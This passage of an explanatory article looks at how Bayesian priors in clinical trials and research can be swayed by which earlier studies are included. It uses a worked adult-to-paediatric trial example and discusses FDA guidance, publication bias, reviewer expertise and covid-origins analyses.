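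According to the Duke Margolis Institute, the only other regulators to have issued guidance or reflection papers on Bayesian methods are the Chinese medicines agency and the European Medicines Agency (EMA). The EMA also held a workshop whose themes included transparent priors and sensitivity analysis.

### Which past studies count

A company can follow all of these recommendations and still influence the result through its choice of earlier studies. Suppose there was a second adult trial of the same drug, at a slightly lower dose, in which only 50 of 100 patients recovered. The company excludes it because of the dose. A critic thinks the difference in dose is unimportant and combines the two trials. The company and the critic then both discount their adult data to the equivalent of data from 20 children, so their priors have the same effective sample size.

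| Earlier evidence | Prior | Probability that the drug works, if 24 of 40 children recover | Success at 0.975? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial only | Beta(15, 7) | 0.98 | Yes |
| Both trials | Beta(13, 9) | 0.94 | No |

Neither prior conflicts with the children's results, and the company has disclosed everything. The outcome depends on whether the difference in dose is a good reason to ignore the second trial. Pharmacologists have to judge that, and no rule about priors can settle it. Reviewers would at least know about the exclusion and could ask for an analysis that includes the second trial.

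Writing the selection criteria in advance helps less when the company already knows the results of the earlier studies. A company that ran both adult trials would know, while drafting a rule about doses, which trial the rule would exclude. The FDA suggests that it can be better to settle the details of borrowing before anyone has seen the results of the earlier trials, but this is impossible if those trials have already reported. The FDA also warns that a company that reanalyses completed studies to make them match the new trial may end up fitting its methods to results that were high by chance.

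A systematic search also can't find a study that nobody published or registered. If disappointing trials are more likely to go unreported, even an honest company will start with a prior that is too favourable.

### Fields without a regulator

Most researchers don't have to submit their priors to anyone before collecting data, but they can use voluntary checklists. In its course materials for Bayesian analysis, Utrecht University (2023) tells researchers to keep a log of every decision, to report the source, reason and exact form of each prior, and to show how other priors would change the results. These instructions are similar to the FDA's recommendations, but a researcher can ignore them or write the log after seeing the data.

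Journal reviewers could enforce such standards if they had the expertise. A participant in *All About That Bayes* said that so few people in software engineering use Bayesian methods that one can usually guess who wrote a Bayesian paper. Another participant expected the FDA's draft to encourage wider use. If use grows faster than expertise, more papers will go to reviewers who can't tell a reasonable prior from a loaded one.

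Rules about priors would also do little to constrain some of the most contentious Bayesian analyses. *Bayesian Comparison of Covid Origins Hypotheses* (2026) notes that earlier analyses of whether the virus came from animals or a laboratory arrived at widely different odds. Most of the variation came from a few extremely large likelihood ratios. An analyst can start from even odds, disclose them, and still reach almost any conclusion by assigning one large ratio. The paper recommends a hierarchical model that allows for doubts about the reliability of each piece of evidence. This would restrain the largest ratios, but the analyst would also have to decide how reliable each piece is.
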